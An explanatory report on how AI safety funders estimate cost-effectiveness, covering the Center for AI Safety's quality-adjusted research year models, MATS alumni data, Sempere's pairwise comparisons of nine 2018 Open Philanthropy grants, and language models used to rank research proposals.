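The team measured benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), a name similar to health economics' quality-adjusted life year. One QARY is a year of labour (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community. The scientist works now and at peak productivity, stays in the AI profession, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the problem of stopping models from failing on inputs designed to fool them.

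Labour that differs from this reference gets a higher or lower weight, and each weight is a rate of exchange. If the funder would trade ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on another topic, that topic has a relevance of 10. "Scientist-equivalence" compares a professor's, engineer's or student's hour with a scientist's in the same way, and "ability" compares a stronger or weaker researcher with an average one. For one participant, over the 60 years after the programme begins,

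QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*.

The five factors inside the integral can change from year to year. The team calculated the integral with and without the programme and counted only the difference as the programme's benefit.

The Center's simplest example is a programme with 100 participants that costs $100,000. Each participant would otherwise spend 60 years on topics with no relevance to safety, but the programme gives them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. Every other factor is 1, so each participant adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs and the group adds 60, or 600 QARYs per $1 million.

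### One social event, stage by stage

In four stages, the team replaced these simple assumptions with estimates for real programmes. The most striking results were for the ML Safety Social, an event at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

| Stage | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and attendance | 180 | 34,000 |
| Weights for professors, scientists, engineers and students | 400 | 77,000 |
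| Ability and relevance | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 150 | 29,000 |

The first figure is more than fifty times the simple example's because the event cost less than $20 a head ($5,200 for about 300 people), while the simple programme costs $1,000 a head.

At the second stage, the team counted a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. After graduation, a PhD student's weight rises to about 0.67, the average over the jobs they might get. The average attendee at the social counted as about 2.2 scientists because enough of them were professors. The same weights cut the estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition, from 1,800 to 690 QARYs per $1 million, because many entrants were engineers.

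The third stage raises the estimate fivefold. The team left everyone's ability at 1, so the increase comes from relevance. A participant's average relevance rises by 0.01 in the simple example and by about 0.05 in the team's estimate for the social. For the prize, for example, the team gave a relevance of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. They judged that entrants other than the engineers already did half of their research on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They also judged that the competition would shift 2% of these entrants' later research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15.

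The last stage divides the estimate by 14, almost entirely because of discounting. The team valued research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work done now, which is a reduction by a factor of 13 before accounting for people leaving the profession or slowing down.

The final estimate for the social is therefore roughly the product of four numbers:

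310 attendees × 2.2 scientists each × 0.051 relevance × 4.3 discounted years ≈ 150 QARYs.

### Which inputs anyone had counted

The team based the four numbers on very different evidence, taking its inputs from records, a survey of practitioners (people with direct experience of the programmes) and the Center's own staff.

| Input for the social | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5,200, about half of it fixed | counted |
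| Attendance | about 310 | rough count of people who stayed more than five minutes |
| Mix of professors, scientists, engineers and students | average weight 2.2 | practitioners and staff |
| Weight of each role | 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 | staff |
| Ability | 1 | staff |
| Topics that attendees work on before and after | relevance up by about 0.05 | survey of practitioners, which staff adjusted |
| Relevance of each topic | up to 100 times adversarial robustness | staff |
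| Productivity and chance of staying in AI | curves over 60 years | practitioners and staff |
| Research discount rate | 20% a year | staff |

The team counted only the cost and the attendance. No attendee described their own research before and after the event, so the estimated rise in relevance reflects other people's beliefs about the attendees. The Center for AI Safety says that most of its assumptions came second-hand, "following a short moment of thought", before staff adjusted them for consistency. Health economists would not accept this process as structured elicitation, and the staff who adjusted the answers had their own views about the programmes. The Center calls its way of estimating relevance "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

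### The ranking

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
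| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 6,000. Most of the gap between the professional programmes and the baselines comes from the cost per participant, which is about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, compared with $500,000 for the scientist.

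Atlas scores lower because it was expensive and its participants, given their age, would start research late. It also had aims other than technical research, which the QARY does not measure. Its organisers were too busy to supply inputs, and the team says it leaned towards optimism to compensate. The student group is a composite of several real ones. The Center was evaluating some of its own work, which could bias the results, but it gave its summer course the second-lowest score in the table.

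The assumptions are less favourable to the baselines than to the other programmes. In both baselines, a researcher with ten times average ability moves from irrelevant topics to trojans, and the benefit ends when the funding ends, whereas the social's attendees keep their slightly better topics for the rest of their careers. If the scientist also stayed with trojans permanently, the benefit would be about 450 QARYs instead of 84, and the baseline would rise from 170 to about 900 QARYs per $1 million. That would put it above the Trojan Detection Challenge and every student programme, but still below the workshop.

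All the figures are averages at one budget, but a marginal figure can be worked out by comparing the real workshop with the hypothetical one, which has $75,000 less in prize money. The extra $75,000 buys 360 − 250 = 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The social's average is an even worse guide to spending, because a funder with $1 million cannot buy 29,000 QARYs from an event that costs $5,200 and takes place at one conference. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that socials scale less well than workshops and prizes, and suggests that a funder with a sizable budget should pay for several kinds of programme at once.

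The hypothetical prize mainly shows the effect of the relevance weights. It resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge, but offers less prize money and covers power aversion, which staff gave a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojans. Its benefit is about 19 times as large, more than the tenfold difference in relevance, because half of the research by entrants to the trojans competition was already on trojans. For a funder who gives the two topics equal weight, the only reason to prefer the hypothetical prize would be its lower cost.

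The QARY also gives no credit for labour by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a policy grant scores zero however good it is. Changing the weights inside the model cannot fix this. The Center for AI Safety proposes a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods as a partial remedy. QARYs also value effort rather than results. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines for detecting trojans. The prize would have earned the same QARYs if they had worked the same hours and found nothing.

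### The research discount rate

The research discount rate affects the absolute figures more than any other adjustment in the last stage. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of undergraduates about to start their third year, who would finish a PhD in roughly eight years. At a discount rate of 20% a year, research done then is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of research done now, so one research year now equals about 6 then. For someone who thinks each year's delay makes research 20% *more* valuable, one research year now equals only 1 / 1.2⁸, or about 0.23, then. The value of the same student programme differs by a factor of 26 between these two assumptions.

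The case for a 20% annual discount rate rests on two claims: subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, and a new researcher has more influence on a field of 3 people than on one of 300. The team argues that if research on the inner workings of neural networks had begun a year earlier, that subfield might now have 20% more researchers. The team also finds a 30% rate plausible, and notes that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would raise the rate. Logarithmic returns also support a rate near 20%, since the value of one more researcher falls by 20% a year if the field grows by 25% a year. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and growth at that pace would imply a rate of about 50%. One research year now would then be worth as much as 256 research years eight years from now, though a field is unlikely to keep doubling every year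 for that long.

Others think the most valuable safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts, which don't exist yet. The Center replies that present systems are useful small-scale versions of later ones, and that benchmarks in particular should remain useful if architectures change. It grants that some topics, such as power-seeking, will become more relevant as systems improve. The disagreement is as much about the kind of research as about when it is done, so a single rate for all topics is probably too simple.

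The discount rate never changes the order of the professional programmes, because they all affect research that starts at once. It matters a great deal when a funder compares student programmes with professional ones. Before the last stage, the estimate was 18,000 QARYs per $1 million for the undergraduate stipends and 5,500 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. Afterwards, the estimates were 340 and 390. The last stage divided the estimates for the stipends and the summer course by about 50, for Atlas by about 70, and for the student group, some of whose members were already PhD students, by only about 20. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

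### What readers questioned

One reader checked the code for the social and found that, in the code, the event raised attendees' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.257, or about 25%. The reader thought this surprisingly large for one social event and asked whether the team knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun there. The increase is worth about half a QARY per attendee, or nearly 1,000 hours of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness. The reader also noticed that the code divided a total by 400 attendees in one place, while simulated attendance averaged about 312. The post's only two comments are from this reader, and the Center for AI Safety did not answer either.

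The mismatch in attendance would change the result by less than a third, which is too small to matter here. Half a QARY per attendee is harder to judge because it averages very unequal cases. A professor counts as 10 scientists and trojans research has a relevance of 10, so one professor who moves permanently from an irrelevant topic to trojans adds about 10 × 10 × 4.3 = 430 QARYs. The social's 150 QARYs are equivalent to a 35% chance of one such move and no effect on anybody else. This seems more plausible than 1,000 hours from every attendee, though a professor who attends a safety social may already have been moving towards safety research.

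Another reader asked how the team had estimated the share of people who changed topics. A team member replied that practitioners with direct experience had stated their beliefs, that this process was far from perfect, and that the team would prefer to survey participants before and after a programme. They added that this input hardly affects the ranking, because the professional programmes' effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by about 7. The reader objected that the ranking would certainly change if workshops produced a hundred times as many conversions as socials. The objection is sound, because the factor of 2 is itself one of the practitioners' guesses and so can't show that the guesses don't matter.

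Below the student evaluation, readers asked why funding one scientist for one year should be worth 84 research years. The team explained that ability and relevance contribute a factor of 10 each, and that discounting and productivity reduce the product from 100 to 84. For the PhD student, the rough calculation was 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for scientist-equivalence × 5 years × 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5. More exact values bring the result close to the published 8.7. A team member defended the low weight on students by saying that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations as new PhD graduates.

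One reader then looked for the ability numbers in the code, found that every ability setting was 1, and asked where the factor of 10 came from. Another asked how the team arrived at average abilities of 1.1 for Atlas participants, 0.9 for the summer course and 1.5 for PhD students in the student group. The Center for AI Safety did not reply to either question in the thread. The student figures make little difference, but the factor of 10 determines how high the baseline is. With average ability, the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and even the summer course would score higher.

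### How far the social's figure could fall

When an input is this doubtful, a funder can use break-even analysis to find how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Multiplying the rival's cost-effectiveness by the programme's cost gives the smallest benefit at which the programme still matches the rival. For the social compared with the scientist, this is 170 × 0.0052 = 0.88, so the social remains the better buy unless its true benefit is below about 0.9 QARYs instead of the estimated 150.

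| Rival | QARYs per $1 million | Social's break-even benefit | How far 150 must fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, benefit ends after a year | 170 | 0.9 QARYs | 170-fold |
| Scientist who stays with the topic for life | 900 | 4.7 QARYs | 32-fold |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 17 QARYs | 9-fold |
| Power aversion prize | 9,900 | 51 QARYs | 3-fold |

The break-even benefit of 0.9 QARYs is equivalent to less than six hours of reference research per attendee, or to a 2% chance that the event permanently moves one scientist from an irrelevant topic to trojans. A funder can think it likely that the event will achieve this benefit without believing that it will produce half a QARY per attendee.

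The Center also states that two plausible views about relevance could change the final impact by more than three orders of magnitude. If that uncertainty applied only to the social, it could reverse the ranking, since the social's figure would need to fall about 170-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. But part of the uncertainty affects both estimates equally. If trojans research deserves a relevance of 1 instead of 10, the scientist's figure falls to 17 per $1 million. If the social moves people towards similar topics, its figure falls by the same factor, to 2,900, and the ratio between them does not change. The share of attendees' research that the event redirects affects only the social's figure. If the 310 people came because they already cared about safety and would have changed topics anyway, the benefit could be close to zero, which would reverse the ranking despite the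 social's large lead.

The Center's robustness tests vary the less contentious inputs and leave relevance to a separate analysis. One test multiplies staff hours by about 1.8 and wages by about 1.3. If all of the social's $2,700 fixed cost is staff time, that cost rises to about $6,400, which exceeds the $5,200 budget and leaves no money for participants. This happens because the test holds the budget fixed. An organiser facing the higher costs would need a few thousand dollars more, and at twice the price the social would still score about 14,500 QARYs per $1 million. The lack of evidence about what attendees did afterwards is a much more serious weakness.

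The comparison with the workshop is closer. The social's estimated average cost-effectiveness is nine times the workshop's, but a guess about changed topics could easily be wrong by that much. The social costs so little that a funder can fund both. The estimates are more useful for deciding whether to spend another $75,000 on workshop prizes, where a funder has to compare the marginal figure of 1,500 per $1 million with other uses of the money.

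### Whether anyone used the models

The code is public in the Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness* repository. By March 2025 the repository contained three sets of changes and no formal releases, so the team does not seem to have maintained the models there after publishing them. A reader asked whether the Center had changed its own programmes because of the results, and got no answer. Readers have used the same unit for other estimates, including one for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme.

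The models' clearest later use is in a December 2023 plan for a project at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports student groups. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, linked to the models as early evidence that building the field was particularly cost-effective. The table supports this only moderately, since the student group's 140 QARYs per $1 million is slightly below the scientist's 170. Covarrubias also called the models "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they left out spillovers, such as one student group helping another to start. The plan proposed a better model of outreach to professors and graduate students, which Covarrubias thought one person could build part-time in under two months.

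CEA advertised for a co-founder in April 2024 to make the project independent. It argued for this from experience with groups and gave no cost-effectiveness figure. According to the listing in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, Covarrubias announced in September 2026 that Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety student groups and runs a mentorship programme, had raised $50 million. That is more than 140 times the budget of the student group in the model, far too large for the model's average to be a guide.

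### What training programmes measure now

Programmes now collect much more information about participants than the Center had in 2023. One of the largest, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations. It also reported that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. MATS gave the same percentages in an earlier call, for people who had finished before 2025.

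These numbers correspond to the second row of the invented training grant, the share of participants who later work in the field, and they are far better than a guess. They still depend on the definition of safety work. For a 2024 extension programme, MATS found 61% of participants in full-time safety work within about five months and another 22% doing some related work, so the share rises to 83% if part-time and loosely related work counts. Somebody who compiled similar figures for another fellowship said they had no formal definition and were "eyeballing it a bit". None of the headline percentages separates fellows who do safety research at an AI company from those in other jobs there, although the two could have relevance weights of 10 and 0 in a QARY model.

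Some surveys also cover what the programme changed. In a MATS survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Another 8% said it had made the publication much better. At a research discount rate of 20% a year, work that arrives six months sooner is worth about 12% more, so acceleration alone would justify only a cheap programme. Most of the benefit has to come from people who would otherwise have done no safety research, or much worse research.

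Self-reports are a weak way to find those people. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their accounts of how the programme affected them are subjective views, not controlled estimates. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for its summer 2026 cohort, which gives it a single list of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Comparing their careers with those of participants could eventually provide much better evidence than alumni's recollections.

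In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to work on them, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, or 25%), while 6 people (2%) named the Atlas Fellowship and 6 named MATS.

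This weakly supports the Center's ranking of student groups above Atlas. Atlas took high-school students, most of whom would have been too young to appear in a 2023 survey of professionals, and MATS was still small. The survey also starts from people who ended up in or near the field. It can show how many of them had been in a student group, but estimating cost-effectiveness requires the share of all student group members who enter the field. Asya, who thinks field-building is underrated, says there is no rigorous way to compare it with direct research.

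Another difficulty is that a participant who gets a job may displace another candidate. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a bottleneck was making hiring extremely selective and keeping promising candidates out, with AI automation further raising the standard required. The Center's models leave out this competition and count each participant who moves to a better topic as a net addition to the field.

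The recent data still allow a break-even analysis. MATS spends at least $27,000 per fellow, made up of a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget. To match the scientist's 170 QARYs per $1 million, the programme needs to add 4.6 QARYs per fellow. An average scientist who spends a whole career on topics with a relevance of 10, instead of irrelevant ones, adds about 45 QARYs at the Center's discount rate. If 80% of fellows have such careers, the programme breaks even when it is the reason for 13% of those careers. Housing, travel, offices and research managers cost extra, and if they bring the total to $81,000 per fellow, the required share is 38%.

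## Ranking nine Open Philanthropy grants by comparing them in pairs

The relevance weights in a quality-adjusted research year are judgements about how many hours on one topic are worth an hour on another. An evaluator can judge whole grants in the same way, by asking how many times as valuable one grant was as another. Evaluators don't have to agree on a unit first, and they can compare a policy grant with a research grant. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this on nine grants that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made in 2018. The experiment was a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which develops tools for estimation.

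### The judges and their task

The nine grants totaled about $4.1 million and were all the AI risk grants above $10,000 listed in Open Philanthropy's database that year. They ranged from $100,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley. One funded scholarships for two researchers, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, which Open Philanthropy put at about $159,000 over two years.

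Sempere recruited six friends or colleagues who knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants: Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one anonymous participant. Each got a briefing that summarised the grants, linked to sources and included some of Sempere's own opinions. Sempere asked them to estimate the grants' relative counterfactual value with hindsight. This meant valuing each grant rather than the project it funded, because another funder might have paid for the project.

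They made their estimates in four steps:

1. An app showed two grants at a time. The participant typed how many times as valuable one was as the other, as a range such as "1 to 10", which the app read as a lognormal distribution with that 90% interval. The app chose the pairs with a sorting procedure, so it did not need all 36. One participant answered 20.
2. In a second tool, participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. One participant estimated that such a year lowers existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points, which ties the whole list to the final goal.
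3. Participants looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour, then divided roughly 100 units of value among the nine.

Two participants skipped parts of this process. One read the notes of the discussion instead of joining it, and the other used only the app before the discussion.

### Reconciling answers that conflict

Suppose a participant judges that grant A is worth 3 times grant B, and that B is worth 4 times grant C. A should then be worth 3 × 4 = 12 times C. But when the participant compares A and C directly in the app, they judge A to be worth 1.5 times C. If A cost $300,000 and C cost $100,000, A was four times as cost-effective as C according to the first two judgements, and half as cost-effective according to the third.

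Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reconciles such answers with logarithms, which turn products into sums. Each answer is treated as the true ratio multiplied by a random error. If *v* is the value of a grant, then

log(stated ratio of *i* to *j*) = log *v*ᵢ − log *v*ⱼ + error.

This is a linear regression, and least squares finds the values that come closest to all the answers. With three grants and three answers, it spreads the disagreement evenly. The total discrepancy is a factor of 8, so each answer changes by a factor of 2, the cube root of 8.

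| Comparison | Stated ratio | Reconciled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 1.5 |
| B to C | 4 | 2 |
| A to C | 1.5 | 3 |

The reconciled ratios are consistent, since 1.5 × 2 = 3, and A and C now tie on value per dollar. Sempere used a simpler rule, taking the geometric mean of the ratios from every route that runs steadily up or down the ordering. This gives √(12 × 1.5), or about 4.2, for A against C. The regression's ratio is lower because it gives the route through B, which contains the errors of two answers, half the weight of the direct answer.

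Ordinary averages of these ratios can contradict each other. If one person thinks A is worth ten times B and another thinks it is worth a tenth of B, the average ratio is 5.05 whether you divide A by B or B by A, so each grant looks about five times as valuable as the other. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 1. But negative numbers have no logarithm, and some participants thought a grant might have done harm, which would make its value negative. Sempere had not planned for this, and it badly distorted some of the combined distributions.

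### One participant's answers

The table shows the order that one participant's answers produced, and how that participant compared each grant with the one below it.

| Grant, highest first | Amount | Times as valuable as the next grant down |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for Cohen and Krasheninnikov | $159,000 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Oxford, research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 | 20 to 50 |
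| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | 10 to 20 |
| AI Impacts | $100,000 | 50 to 200 |
| Ought | $525,000 | 0.1 to 5 |
| MIRI, retraining programme | $150,000 | 10 to 100 |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Stanford, machine learning security | $100,000 | – |

The scholarships' first place is an artefact of using means. The median of a lognormal from 0.01 to 10 is about 0.3, so the participant thought the Oxford grant was probably worth more than the scholarships. But the mean is 2.9, which put the scholarships first. If the app had shown the pair in the opposite order, the same belief would have been entered as "0.1 to 100", with a mean of 29 in Oxford's favour. Medians don't have this problem, because inverting a ratio also inverts its median.

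The participant's answers also conflict. Multiplying the median ratios from the fellowship down to the Stanford grant makes the fellowship about 100,000 times as valuable. When asked to compare the two grants directly, the participant said 400 to 1,000 times, with a median of about 630, which is lower by a factor of about 160.

### What the group concluded

Many participants gave most of the total value to a single grant and thought several others close to worthless. They disagreed about whether some grants had done harm. The Oxford grant, to the group known as GovAI, came out as an outstanding opportunity. Before the discussion, one participant's best guesses gave it 71% of the total value and the scholarships 21.2%, a ratio of 3.3. Most of that lead comes from the Oxford grant's larger size. Per $1 million, it scores 165 units and the scholarships 133.

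The two tools often gave different results for the same person. Five participants used both on all nine grants, and in 19 of the resulting 45 pairs of estimates, the 90% intervals did not overlap. One participant had six such conflicts and another had one. Sempere was very surprised by this, and thought most intervals were too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. One possible reason for the conflicts is that the instructions did not make clear whether a range should cover the grant's actual value or its expected value. A reader illustrated the confusion by asking whether a participant who gives a research direction an 80% chance of being useless should multiply the whole range by 0.2 or stretch it towards zero. The reader would have asked for single numbers. Sempere defended distributions because they can expose disagreements and help show where more information would be useful.

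After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. On a scale where the nine grants share about 100 units, their final ranges for the Oxford grant, from narrowest to widest, were 48 to 90, −16 to 54 (from a participant who allowed for harm), 41 to 124, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, and 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and the widest would overlap with almost any other range. It is hard to tell how much participants changed their estimates, because they gave means before the discussion and medians after it.

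Sempere calls the convergence a weak positive signal of accuracy, since people may agree because they learned from each other or felt social pressure. One participant thought it came from common sense and from people moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons contributed little. Sempere suggests having a separate group estimate the same grants independently, which would be a much better test.

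### Whether the briefing anchored the participants

The opinions in Sempere's briefing could have influenced all six participants in the same direction. Some complained about the opinions and said they had mostly ignored them and used the source links. Others found them useful. Sempere accepts that the briefing might have caused some anchoring but is not particularly worried, because it was written in good faith and anchoring may not matter if the result is accurate. Sempere compares this to forecasters who anchor on a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.

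A commenter replied that forecasters should find their own base rate, and that it is not reassuring when the person who supplied the anchor believes it is accurate. The commenter has the better argument, because a base rate is a count of past cases, while the briefing gave one person's opinions of the grants being evaluated. Anchoring also makes agreement weaker evidence, since six people who start from the same opinion are not judging independently. Sempere would now circulate a mostly factual summary, collect estimates, and only then offer the opinions to anyone who wanted them.

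### The earlier experiment on research works

Six months earlier, Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, had used the app on 15 pieces of writing, from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. The six participants, four of whom also took part in the grants experiment, gave single numbers instead of ranges and spent an hour or two each. Sempere had hoped to build a unit of research value from the results, but found them too inconsistent.

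The participants ranked the works similarly but disagreed widely about the ratios between their values. The most valuable work was worth about 10^5.1 times the least valuable according to one participant, and 10^12.6 times according to another. Participants also contradicted themselves. One chain of Yagudin's answers implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin said 33 when comparing the two directly. One set of Leech's answers implied that two works differed in value by a factor of 10, and another set implied a factor of 50,000 for the same two works.

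In Yagudin's case, as with the fellowship and the Stanford grant, the chain gave a much larger ratio than the direct question. If people generally shrink large ratios when asked about them directly, the spread of a ranking depends partly on how many items lie between the top and the bottom. An evaluator could then make the best grant look better by adding mediocre ones to the list.

Moss applied the regression to these 15 works and measured each person's inconsistency by how far their answers were from the fitted ratios. For five of the six people, a typical answer differed from the fitted ratio by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech, who had made a particular effort to be consistent, the factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 without four outlying answers. Moss advises participants not to aim for consistency, because working out each answer from earlier ones gives the regression less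 new information and makes the result depend on the order of the questions.

Moss also found fairly good agreement between people, 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with pairs of people ranging from 0.40 to 0.91. This probably overstates how well they would agree about grants. Almost anyone would put Shannon's paper far above a forum comment, and a few such easy cases raise the agreement for the whole list. Even so, the combined estimate for Shannon's paper was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference work, a paper on Goodhart's law.

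### Relative value functions

Both experiments asked people to give their estimates as ratios. QURI later proposed storing estimates as ratios too, using relative value functions. A relative value function is a short computer program that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

The main advantage of estimating ratios is that they keep correlations that are lost when each item is estimated separately in a common unit. Suppose $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500. Someone who saw only these ranges and treated them as independent would conclude that $1 has about a one in three chance of being worth more than $5. But the ratio is close to 5 whatever a dollar is worth. The same problem arises with two grants for research on the same topic. If nobody knows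 within a factor of 100 how much the topic matters, the estimates for both grants in basis points will have very wide ranges, even if one grant clearly produced twice as much good research as the other.

People writing such a function do not have to enter every ratio by hand. In QURI's example, the program derives all 16 possible ratios between four items from four lines of code. It calculates every ratio from the same underlying values, so the ratio between two items cannot be 12 by one route and 1.5 by another. Different people can write functions for different sets of grants and join them through a shared item. If two funders disagree about how policy compares with technical research, they may still agree on most ratios within each area, and those ratios stay valid. For items that might have zero or negative value, QURI recommends returning the two values jointly instead of dividing one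 by the other.

One reader pointed out that if the ratios are all consistent, a single row of the table determines the rest, so values in a common unit would contain the same information. QURI similarly told another reader that the table presents an ordinary utility function, provided that the function keeps the joint distribution of the values. The table's advantage is therefore practical. A Monte Carlo model in basis points would preserve the same correlations if it drew each shared input, such as the importance of a topic, once per run and used it for every grant.

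### Language models as judges

Comparing every pair takes people too long, because *N* proposals make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 proposals. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to make these comparisons for proposals requesting time on three instruments at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The model read two proposals, summarised and compared them, and then named a winner or a tie. At $0.0046 per comparison, all 1,225 pairs would cost less than $6, while the team estimated that a single human review costs $55.

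To turn wins into a ranking, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

The rank correlation between the model and human reviewers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, varied from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the rounds of applications. The team also compared both rankings with the later publications of accepted proposals. The model scored 0.481 and the reviewers 0.474 on one instrument, and 0.542 and 0.514 on another. A ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. The model did no worse than the reviewers mainly because neither could predict publications, at least among proposals good enough to be accepted.

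Other tests had models score proposals one at a time and found weaker agreement with experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.22 with expert scores. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from a model that saw only titles and summaries, and was about 56% of the correlation between human reviewers. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The correlations seemed too weak for models to replace experts on the final panel, but Thelwall thinks the scores might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one of several reviewers.

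These studies used small or inexpensive models, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the correlations are a poor guide to what a funder would get now. A bigger limitation for ranking by cost-effectiveness is that none of the three studies collected ratios. Bradley–Terry strengths measure how reliably one proposal beats another, not by how much. If A is slightly better than B and the model picks A every time, A's estimated strength can be far higher than B's even though the two are worth nearly the same. A funder could ask a current model for ratios and apply Moss's regression to the answers. The nine grants would make a poor test, because Sempere's results may be in the model's training data.

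### What a ratio leaves out

Pairwise comparison is fairly quick. Sempere estimates that the whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and that evaluating all 300 to 1,000 grants the effective altruism community makes each year would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time people. But if the judges are grantmakers who each move $15,000 an hour, evaluating one grant delays about $40,000 to $70,000 of other grants, which is a lot for a $100,000 grant.

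The relative estimates are also hard to check. Sempere compared them with a more explicit estimate of GovAI's effect, which multiplied a 12% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well. The product is 16 basis points. Sempere reported 8.1, which is the result of also multiplying by the original 50%. For a version with ranges instead of single numbers, Sempere reported 52 basis points, but multiplying the means of those ranges gives only about 5. A commenter objected that the model omitted GovAI's most important effect, bringing people into the field. Readers can find such errors and omissions because they can see every factor, but they can't recalculate a bare judgement that one grant was worth 3.3 times another. Sempere recommends explicit models for important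 decisions and relative estimates for smaller ones.

No later event can prove a ratio of values right or wrong. Sempere's participants judged the grants four years afterwards, when they could see what the recipients had produced, and still disagreed. QURI suggests scoring relative value functions against a panel's verdict, which would measure how well an estimator predicts other people's opinions. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch compared 18 AI safety proposals using forecasts that can be checked against events. For each proposal, it forecast whether an outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the action was a sitting parliamentarian signing a public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it was a leading AI company or a government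 institute documenting its use of the tools in an official evaluation.

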